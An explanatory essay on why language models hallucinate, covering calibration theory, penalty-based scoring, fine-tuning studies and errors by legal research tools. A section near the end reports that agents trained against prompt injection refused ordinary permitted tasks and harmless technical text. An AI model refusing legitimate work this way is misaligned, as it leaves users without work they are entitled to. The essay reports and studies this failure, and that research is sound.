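The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid statement. In the example of the 1,000 people, a model could therefore give the 800 birthdays it has learned, decline to answer about the other 200 people and never make an error. This is compatible with the theorem because δ would rise. If the training distribution contained no "I don't know", the statements the judge accepts would make up only 80% of it but receive all of the model's probability, so δ would be 20%, which cancels the lower bound.

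Pretraining tends not to produce such a model. If the accepted statements had 100% of the model's probability but made up only 80% of the training distribution, the model could lower its training penalty by shifting some probability to the other 20%. Training continues these shifts until δ is close to zero. The training text also does little to teach the model when to write "I don't know", because writers use the phrase for gaps in their own knowledge rather than the model's. A biographer who writes down a birthday usually knows it, so a model that imitates biographers learns to state birthdays.

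Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated if its δ is small. Rabanser and colleagues measured a different kind of calibration in agents, which compares stated confidence with success. A model that gave 800 correct birthdays with full confidence and declined 200 times would be perfectly calibrated in this second sense, but it would imitate its training text poorly.

The pretrained model's probabilities contain the right amount of doubt, since they are spread over 365 dates, but a reader sees only the one date the model generates. Asking again can reveal the doubt. Two dates picked at random match only once in 365 times, so a system that declined to answer whenever two answers differed would stop nearly all of these guesses. Other researchers have used such inconsistencies to detect hallucinations. The method fails if the model keeps choosing the same wrong date.

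The theorem applies only to pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. As a counterexample, they describe a program that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Fine-tuning and feedback training can move a model away from its training distribution. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after feedback training. The theorem is therefore a reason for critics to expect falsehoods from pretraining, but it doesn't show that later training can't remove them.

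OpenAI adds that a small model can sometimes recognise its limits more easily than a large one. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned some must judge each time whether it has learned enough to answer.

### Limits on systems that can decline

A system that declines whenever it is unsure may answer very little. Kalai's database program makes no mistakes, but it can't answer questions that aren't on its list.

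Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024), and later Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2025), studied a similar trade-off for systems that see examples of a language and must produce new sentences in it. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, for many classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid sentences or fail to produce some valid ones. Someone who learned English from a phrase book must similarly either repeat a few safe sentences or risk mistakes in new ones. This trade-off concerns what a model can produce, whereas the birthday theorem gives a minimum error rate for a model that matches its training distribution.

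Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, describes a limit that holds for any computer program, however it was made. A formal theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication can prove some statements and disprove others, and it leaves the rest undecided. No program can reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to every statement and always say "yes" to the provable ones and "no" to the disprovable ones, even if any of the three replies is allowed for the undecided ones.

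The proof is by contradiction. If the program existed, a computer could determine whether any given statement belongs to the set that receives a "yes". That set would contain every provable statement and no disprovable one, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no computer can determine membership in such a set. A program that alternates between searching for a proof and searching for a disproof would eventually settle every statement that has either. But it would search forever on a statement that has neither, because it could never establish that it should abstain.

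So a program that never gives a wrong answer must abstain on some questions that have a provable answer. As Imamura stresses, this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't estimate how often a real system will be wrong. It also doesn't apply to every subject. For example, an algorithm can settle every arithmetic statement that uses only addition. The limit applies to hand-written programs as much as to language models, so it is no reason to distrust pretraining in particular.

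### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is always the better choice. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses would score about 10 points, compared with zero for a model that always declines, but it would also make about 3,640 false statements.

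Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for it, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers argue that developers who want high scores will train models to guess, and that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't change this while the main rankings still reward accuracy.

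Results from two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can hide:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy, which shows that developers don't always follow the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues support their account of the incentive with their survey of tests. They did not run an experiment that changed the scoring during training and measured the effect.

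### Stating the cost of a mistake

Their remedy is to take off points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question, which makes the scoring rubric open. The instructions would ask the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

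points from answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3 and 90% a penalty of 9. A model that is 80% sure should answer at a penalty of 3, where it expects 0.2 points, but not at a penalty of 9, where it expects to lose a point.

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold because otherwise no single model can be best. A bold model would win if the penalty for mistakes were small, and a cautious one if it were large. When the question states the threshold, one model can adjust to any threshold. Researchers can then check whether it gives fewer but more accurate answers as the threshold rises.

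Applying these penalties to the SimpleQA results gives the following scores per 100 questions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | −651 | −212 |

A penalty of 0.05 points is enough to put the newer model ahead. But a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both models at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The two models were not told of any penalty and might have declined more often if they had been, so the table is not a fair test of an open rubric.

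The paper acknowledges gaps in its proposal. The proposal treats all wrong answers alike, although a wrong dose of medicine is worse than a wrong birthday. It also fits short answers better than biographies, because one false date among fifty true claims would make the whole biography count as an error.

### Whether models can tell when to decline

An open rubric helps only if the model can tell its likely errors from its likely successes. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that separates the two inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed questions the models could answer with questions that had no known answer and questions about passages that lacked the necessary information. Before a model generated anything, the researchers compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely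 first token of a phrase such as "Don't know".

The difference between the two scores helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given a random question of each kind, a model leaned further towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time, averaged over all models and tests. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

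Nguyen and colleagues traced this decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and later ones pushed against it, often too weakly. When the researchers trained a small separate program on the values inside these components, its decisions about whether to answer were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own scores. The program also improved decisions on tests it hadn't been trained on.

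This supports the view that some hallucinations occur because models don't use the information they have about their own uncertainty. But it may not apply to birthdays. A model could often recognise an unanswerable question about the distant future from its wording, which would itself be a shortcut. A question about a birthday is worded the same way whether or not the model has learned the date.

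### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that takes off points for wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100 and amounts to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer scores zero, so a wrong answer carries the equivalent of a penalty of 1.

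The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%, compared with 11% for Carbon.

This hallucination rate is not the share of a model's answers that are false. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct:

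wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. A model that gets 95% of questions right and guesses wrongly on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers are false. If another model gets 10% right, gets 9% wrong and declines the rest, its rate is 10%, but nearly half of the answers it gives are false.

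Readers can use the published figures to estimate how often the leading models were wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* also reports results for Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test. The two versions use different questions, so their results aren't comparable.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | False share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
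| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 51% | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 19% | 51% | 23% |

On the older version, Argon and Astra have almost the same main score, about 44, although Astra answered far more questions correctly and also made far more false statements. Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. With a penalty of 9, Carbon would still have a positive score on the new version, while Claude Fable 5.1 would have about −130.

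Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the test began in November 2025. The best score has since risen to 54, even though the new version left out questions that had become too easy. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the rise, because scores on published and unpublished questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test as one of nine in the company's main ranking, so at least one prominent ranking now penalises guessing, as Kalai and colleagues recommended.

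The Google models' low error rates count against the critics' fourth premise, at least as it applies to recognising doubt. These models also began with pretraining, yet they now decline most of the questions they can't answer. Carbon still gives about one false answer for every thirteen correct ones on this test, and users have no simple way to tell which answers are false.

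## Fine-tuning on new facts and on corrective examples

Developers could fine-tune a model on the dates it is missing if it guesses birthdays, or on sentence pairs for which word matching fails if it relies on matching words. The critics' fourth premise implies that neither would achieve much, because fine-tuning would adjust the model's shortcuts without replacing them. Researchers have tried both, with different results.

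### Sorting facts by what a model knows

Several AI researchers had suspected that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up, because it trains the model to state claims it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time. They turned facts from a public database into questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

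To find out which facts the model already knew, the researchers collected 170 of its answers to each question. They used ten prompts, each with four solved examples, and for each prompt took one answer with random sampling off and 16 with it on.

| Category | Answers with sampling off | Answers with sampling on | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
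| Maybe known | sometimes right | any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The sorting seems to have worked, since no fine-tuned model later got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

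The researchers then made fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested each fine-tuned model on other questions, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and its accuracy on other questions was lower the more unknown facts the set contained. A simple formula described the pattern well:

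accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

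Fine-tuning on one category at a time made the effect clearer:

| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered them correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning. The damage also spread to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning set. Gekhman and colleagues took this to mean that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. They suggested stopping training early or removing unknown facts from the data. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 models reported trying to match their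 fine-tuning examples to what the models already knew.

### Interference between similar names

A later study that Zorik Gekhman also co-wrote, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), points to a different cause. Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the effect on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest, accuracy on well-known facts outside the fine-tuning set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts.

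They then taught the model invented facts about places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but a million facts about realistic names cost 39 points of accuracy on real places, whereas the identifiers never cost more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily with how closely the model's internal representations of the invented names resembled those of real cities:

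| Similarity to real cities (maximum 1) | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 0.45 (identifiers) | 2.1 points |
| 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| 0.71 (realistic names) | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which similar names share storage. Suppose it learns that Bergadena is in Greece. That training step also changes its score for the answer "Greece" when the question is about Milan, by

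η × a × ρ

where η is the size of the training step, a is how strongly the step favours "Greece", and ρ is the overlap between the internal representations of Bergadena and Milan. After enough such steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". An identifier has little overlap with Milan, so learning its country hardly affects the answer.

If the model had learned a general habit of guessing, the damage should have been equal in both conditions, because the model had no basis for either kind of fact. The experiment doesn't entirely rule out such a habit, since a model could learn to guess only about strings that look like identifiers. But Kaplan and colleagues also found that the internal representations of real places shifted about twice as far after training on realistic names. Interference would explain this shift better.

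They found two ways to prevent most of the loss. One updates only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. The model then learned to answer in the required form and kept 93% accuracy on the old facts, but learned almost none of the new ones. The other, self-distillation, penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. Both methods also reduced the loss when the researchers fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary instructions. Teaching a model new facts therefore need not cause the damage that Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024.

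### Does fine-tuning only teach style?

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models gain most of their factual knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use. If that is true, fine-tuning could do little to make a model reliable where it had learned only a shortcut in pretraining.

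Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. People then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of leading systems. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of another OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%. The researchers also checked 50 answers themselves and judged that 44 met the request.

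People's preferences are weak evidence about ability, however, because a fluent answer can be wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model on the same 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The first copy got 14.7% of school maths problems right and the second got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it chose the first copy's 84% of the time and the second's less than 1% of the time.

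Raghavendra and colleagues also found that about 100 examples were enough to remove most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as examples were added, up to the full set of 7,500. Gekhman and colleagues' results are also evidence against the idea that only style matters. Fine-tuning on maybe-known facts instead of highly known ones raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts from 60% to 70%, although the questions had the same format.

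In these cases, fine-tuning may have made an existing ability easier to use rather than created a new one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tries to make this distinction measurable. It defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. The program may contain instructions, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. If a very short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model.

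No method is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. Without adaptation, their pretrained models solved between 3% and 30% of school maths problems. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the largest model's accuracy to 72%. This supports a limited form of the hypothesis, because 545 bytes can't hold much mathematics.

Reaching a model's best performance took far more bits. For a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, the shortest program found was about 5 million bits. After the developers had trained the model further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The developers' use of similar maths problems in training may explain part of that change.

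On this account, pretraining makes an ability available and later training makes it easy to use. Later training therefore changes more than style, which matters for reliability because users can't be expected to find the right program for each task. Fine-tuning also doesn't always draw on abilities the model already has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

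### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Unknown facts can be useful in fine-tuning if the label is changed. Gekhman and colleagues took a set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The table shows the results as shares of all test questions:

| Label for unknown facts | Passes through the data | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
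| The true answer | best stopping point | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | best stopping point | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| The true answer | 50 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34% | 21% | 44% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half but also reduced right answers by 7 percentage points. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, the score at the best stopping point would rise from −14 to 14 per 100 questions. Of the answers the model still gave, 62% were right, compared with the 43% expected if it had declined questions at random. Further training no longer made those answers less accurate.

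Hanning Zhang and colleagues had proposed a similar method, R-Tuning, in 2023. They asked the model each training question and compared its answer with the correct one. Then they fine-tuned it to add that it was sure where it had been right and unsure where it had been wrong. These "sure" and "unsure" labels depend on what the model knows, so a developer has to make new ones for a model that knows different facts.

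Katie Kang and colleagues examined in 2024 why such labels work. As Gekhman and colleagues summarise it, a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions in the way its training examples responded to unfamiliar questions. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the professions of people it has never encountered, and 60% of them are footballers. If it can't tell the unfamiliar names apart, it gets the lowest penalty by giving "footballer" a probability of 60%. Its most probable answer about another unfamiliar person will then be "footballer". If every unfamiliar name in training were labelled "I don't know", the same process would make it decline.

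Fine-tuning can therefore, without teaching a model the answer to a question, change how it responds when it doesn't know. Under the critics' third premise, a system can be reliable by detecting that it may be wrong, and this is a direct way to meet that condition. But it works only if the model can distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar names in training all looked foreign, for instance, the model could learn to decline whenever a name looked foreign.

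### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Fine-tuning can also target a shortcut directly. In group reweighting, developers divide the training examples by whether the cue gives the right answer, then give more weight to the examples where it doesn't. In the first worked example, the cue matched the label 95% of the time and the cause matched it 90% of the time. If each exception to the cue counts 19 times as much as each of the other examples, the two groups have equal weight. The cue is then right on only half of the weighted data while the cause is still right on 90%, so a learner does better by following the cause.

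To do this, developers must know what the cue is, know which examples contradict it, and have enough of those examples. In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues proposed a version that keeps shifting weight to the group on which the model does worst. They found that unless they limited how closely a large network could fit its training examples, it could memorise the few exceptions among them and still fail on new ones.

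A 2021 method called Just Train Twice requires less knowledge because nobody has to label the exceptions in the training set. It trains one model, finds the examples that model gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second. Its developers still used a small labelled set to choose the settings.

In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed a repair that needed less computation. They retrained only the last layer of a trained image classifier, the layer that combines the network's internal signals into an answer. For this they used a small set of images in which the misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird, no longer indicated the label. This worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

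The worked example shows why it can. The best learner gives the cue a weight of 2.94, more than the cause's 2.20. On the small balanced set, the cue is right only half the time, so its weight, the logarithm of its odds, falls to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The network still detects the cue but no longer uses it. The repair works only if someone knows the cue well enough to collect the balanced set and the network already encodes the cause. The repair would not have helped the orbit model calculate forces from distances, which it represented only roughly.

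Kirichenko and colleagues' method leaves the shortcut in the network but redirects the answer away from it, which is enough for reliability in this case. Redirection can also go wrong. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied whether language models could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI. Simple classifiers could usually read the difference from the models' internal values, but the models' own answers reflected it poorly. He then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data. Answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted for chat messages, where the model tended to favour "AI" more for human messages than for AI ones.

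Every label was correct, but the examples all came from one kind of text and apparently trained the model to rely on a feature that indicates AI writing in news but human writing in chats. As with the coloured digits, examples from a single source could not show that the feature was unreliable. In a more encouraging case from the same study, several pretrained models were bad at judging whether negated statements were true, although their internal values distinguished true from false almost perfectly. The developers' ordinary later training corrected most of this problem. Laubrock's text collections are not public, but others can repeat the test with negated statements.

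### Practice on synthetic causal problems

Shurui Gui and Shuiwang Ji's causality-aware post-training (2025) targets shortcuts that involve familiar words. It replaces the events in a problem with arbitrary symbols before fine-tuning, so that the model can't rely on their usual associations. Developers don't need to list every misleading association, but they do need to know that these associations come from the names of the events and that the rest of the problem contains what the model should use.

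One of their tests was CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Suppose 70% of patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 40% of the others. The drug may have helped, or healthier patients may have been more likely to take it. A CLADDER question includes what influences what and the probabilities needed to decide.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that many of these questions have much easier solutions. A model can nearly always answer one common type by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". For another type, the answer depends only on whether the question contains a negation. Replacing the events with symbols would preserve both patterns, so success on CLADDER can't show that Gui and Ji's method removed the model's shortcuts.

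Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had scored between 52% and 64%. All four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 examples and 94% after training on 16,000. To test how well shortcuts alone could perform, they also trained a random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees. It used only surface features, such as the length of the question and which of two numbers was larger, and scored 87%.

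They tested whether the gains transferred to CounterBench, a separate collection of causal questions where guessing scores 50%:

| System | Accuracy on CounterBench |
|---|---|
| The four open models before fine-tuning | 50% to 51% |
| The same models after 4,000 CLADDER examples | 59% to 72% |
| Random forest trained on CLADDER | 79% |
| Commercial models | 49% to 52% |

Fine-tuning clearly taught the open models something that carried over to a second test. But the random forest, which does no causal reasoning, transferred better, so the gain is not evidence that the models learned to reason causally. A developer who had checked only for improvement on the second test, without comparing the models to a simple classifier, would have missed this.

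The commercial models, some of which score above 90% on CLADDER, did no better than guessing on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues suspect that these models had seen CLADDER questions in training. As evidence, they report that five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the description of the causal structure was removed from the questions. Still, it is surprising that even reasoning models scored no better than chance on CounterBench, and that result needs an independent check.

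### When training against attacks damages ordinary work

Corrective examples can also teach a model a new shortcut. Developers fine-tune agents on pairs of harmless and malicious inputs to make them ignore hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) compared five models trained this way with undefended ones on 97 everyday tasks, such as banking and travel. The defended models' completion rates were 1 to 49.5 percentage points lower, depending on the defence and the model.

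Many failures came at the first step, before the agent had read anything from outside. The agent either refused to use its tools or produced an action the software couldn't interpret. Four of the five defended models also refused harmless technical text more often than the undefended models did, and four recognised fewer of the difficult attacks.

Li and Zhao conclude that the models had learned to react to surface patterns such as suspicious words. The refusals of harmless text fit this conclusion well, because words like "bypass" and "override" are common in both attacks and technical manuals. The garbled actions are less clearly the result of a shortcut, since fine-tuning may just have disrupted the format the agent needed. They also didn't always make the task fail. One model failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of them.

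The smallest loss was 1 point, for a defence that Meta had trained, but the baseline was a slightly older version of the underlying model. All the models were small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters. The wide range of losses suggests that the damage comes from particular training data and methods, not from defensive fine-tuning itself. Developers can detect the damage only if they test models on ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

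## Retrieval in legal research tools

Fine-tuning is a slow way to add new facts to a model, and it can damage what the model learned earlier. Retrieval avoids both problems because the system looks facts up instead of learning them. It seems well suited to law because legal databases record the outcomes of obscure lawsuits, which are almost as hard to guess as a stranger's birthday.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both launched AI tools with retrieval in late 2023. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

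### From a question to a cited answer

A typical retrieval system works in four steps, and each can go wrong.

1. **Split the documents.** A program cuts every document into passages. A cut can separate a rule from its exception, or a losing argument from the sentence in which the judge rejects it.
2. **Index the passages.** Another program turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The embedding may not reflect whether a higher court has since reversed the decision.
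3. **Fetch the closest passages.** The system makes an embedding of the question and picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar. It can miss the decisive passage or fetch a misleading one with similar wording.
4. **Generate an answer.** The model receives the question with the passages and writes an answer. It can misread the passages, ignore them or cite them for claims they don't support.

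A common measure of the similarity between two embeddings a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of a · a. The simplest embedding counts how often each word occurs. With it, "The court upheld the law" scores 6/7 = 0.86 against "The court rejected the law", which means the opposite, but only 4/7 = 0.57 against "The judges approved the statute", which means nearly the same.

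BERT made the same word-matching mistake on HANS, but here it affects which evidence the model receives. Modern systems make the embeddings with a neural network, which brings synonyms closer together, but they still measure how alike two texts are. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that relevance in law also depends on the court, the place and the date. There may be no document that settles a new legal question.

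### The Stanford test of legal tools

Magesh and colleagues, from Stanford and Yale, tested the companies' claims with 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, including questions from bar exam preparation
- 70 on law that differs between places or has changed
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels

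The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't select the ones that the tools got wrong. They then graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers that lacked citations for their main claims.

This definition is broader than the one the companies use. LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues note that a tool that cited the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would count as hallucination-free by that standard.

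| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so its 33% hallucination rate gives a rough idea of how much retrieval helped. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to answer when it would otherwise have declined. Each rate also has a margin of error of 5 to 7 percentage points because the test had only about 200 questions.

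Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it did not fully answer most questions. When it did, the answer was wrong or wrongly cited nearly half the time (last column). Its refusals seem to have had little to do with which questions it would get wrong.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances for error. If the risk of error per word were the same, Lexis+ AI's error rate of 21% would rise to 1 − 0.79^(350/219) = 31% at Westlaw's length. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

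Grading these answers takes judgement. When a fourth person regraded 48 of them without seeing the original grades, the new grades matched the originals 85% of the time.

### A search for a judge who never existed

The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real case. The researchers suspect that the search picked this document because it uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and names the plaintiff as William Luther.

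The model then attributed the opinion to Wilgarten but described an appeal from "Judge Ellis's decision", although Judge Brinkema had written the opinion. It also called the case notable, though other courts had hardly ever cited it. The right answer was that the database contained no judge named Wilgarten. A similarity search always returns the closest passage, so the system needs another way to detect that nothing relevant exists.

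Many other errors came from misreading real decisions. Judges describe the arguments they reject, so a decision can clearly state a rule that the court refuses to adopt. Lexis+ AI reported that Missouri had made it a crime to camp on state land without permission, and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court struck that law down. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided about repaying fraudulent loans. It also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

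In several answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag. If so, this safeguard hid the warning from readers without removing the false claim.

These errors are harder to catch than invented cases. A lawyer can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to discover that it contradicts the tool's answer.

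### The dispute over the Westlaw test

The first version of the study, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practical guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. That version did not include Westlaw's research tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the objection that this comparison was unfair. The executive's claim of "nearly zero" was about the Westlaw tool.

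One question in the study was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. The answer from Ask Practical Law AI failed to mention that she had joined the majority. Greg Lambert, who manages research at a law firm, asked the Westlaw tool the same question and got a correct answer. Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used its product for a purpose it was not designed for.

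The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had three times refused them access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the tool the company had called unsuitable. It also gave twice as many accurate answers. The critics were therefore right that the first comparison had misrepresented the company's products, but wrong that a fairer one would show few hallucinations.

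LexisNexis said its own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, just after the tests. The study's results don't show how that version would have performed. Neither company backed its reply with a public test. The blog LegalAIWorld criticized them for this, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) repeats the criticism.

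### Invented citations in court in 2026

The study tested products that the companies have since replaced. LexisNexis released its newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August. The 2024 rates cannot be used to estimate how often the newer tools fail, but court records show that lawyers who use them still file false citations.

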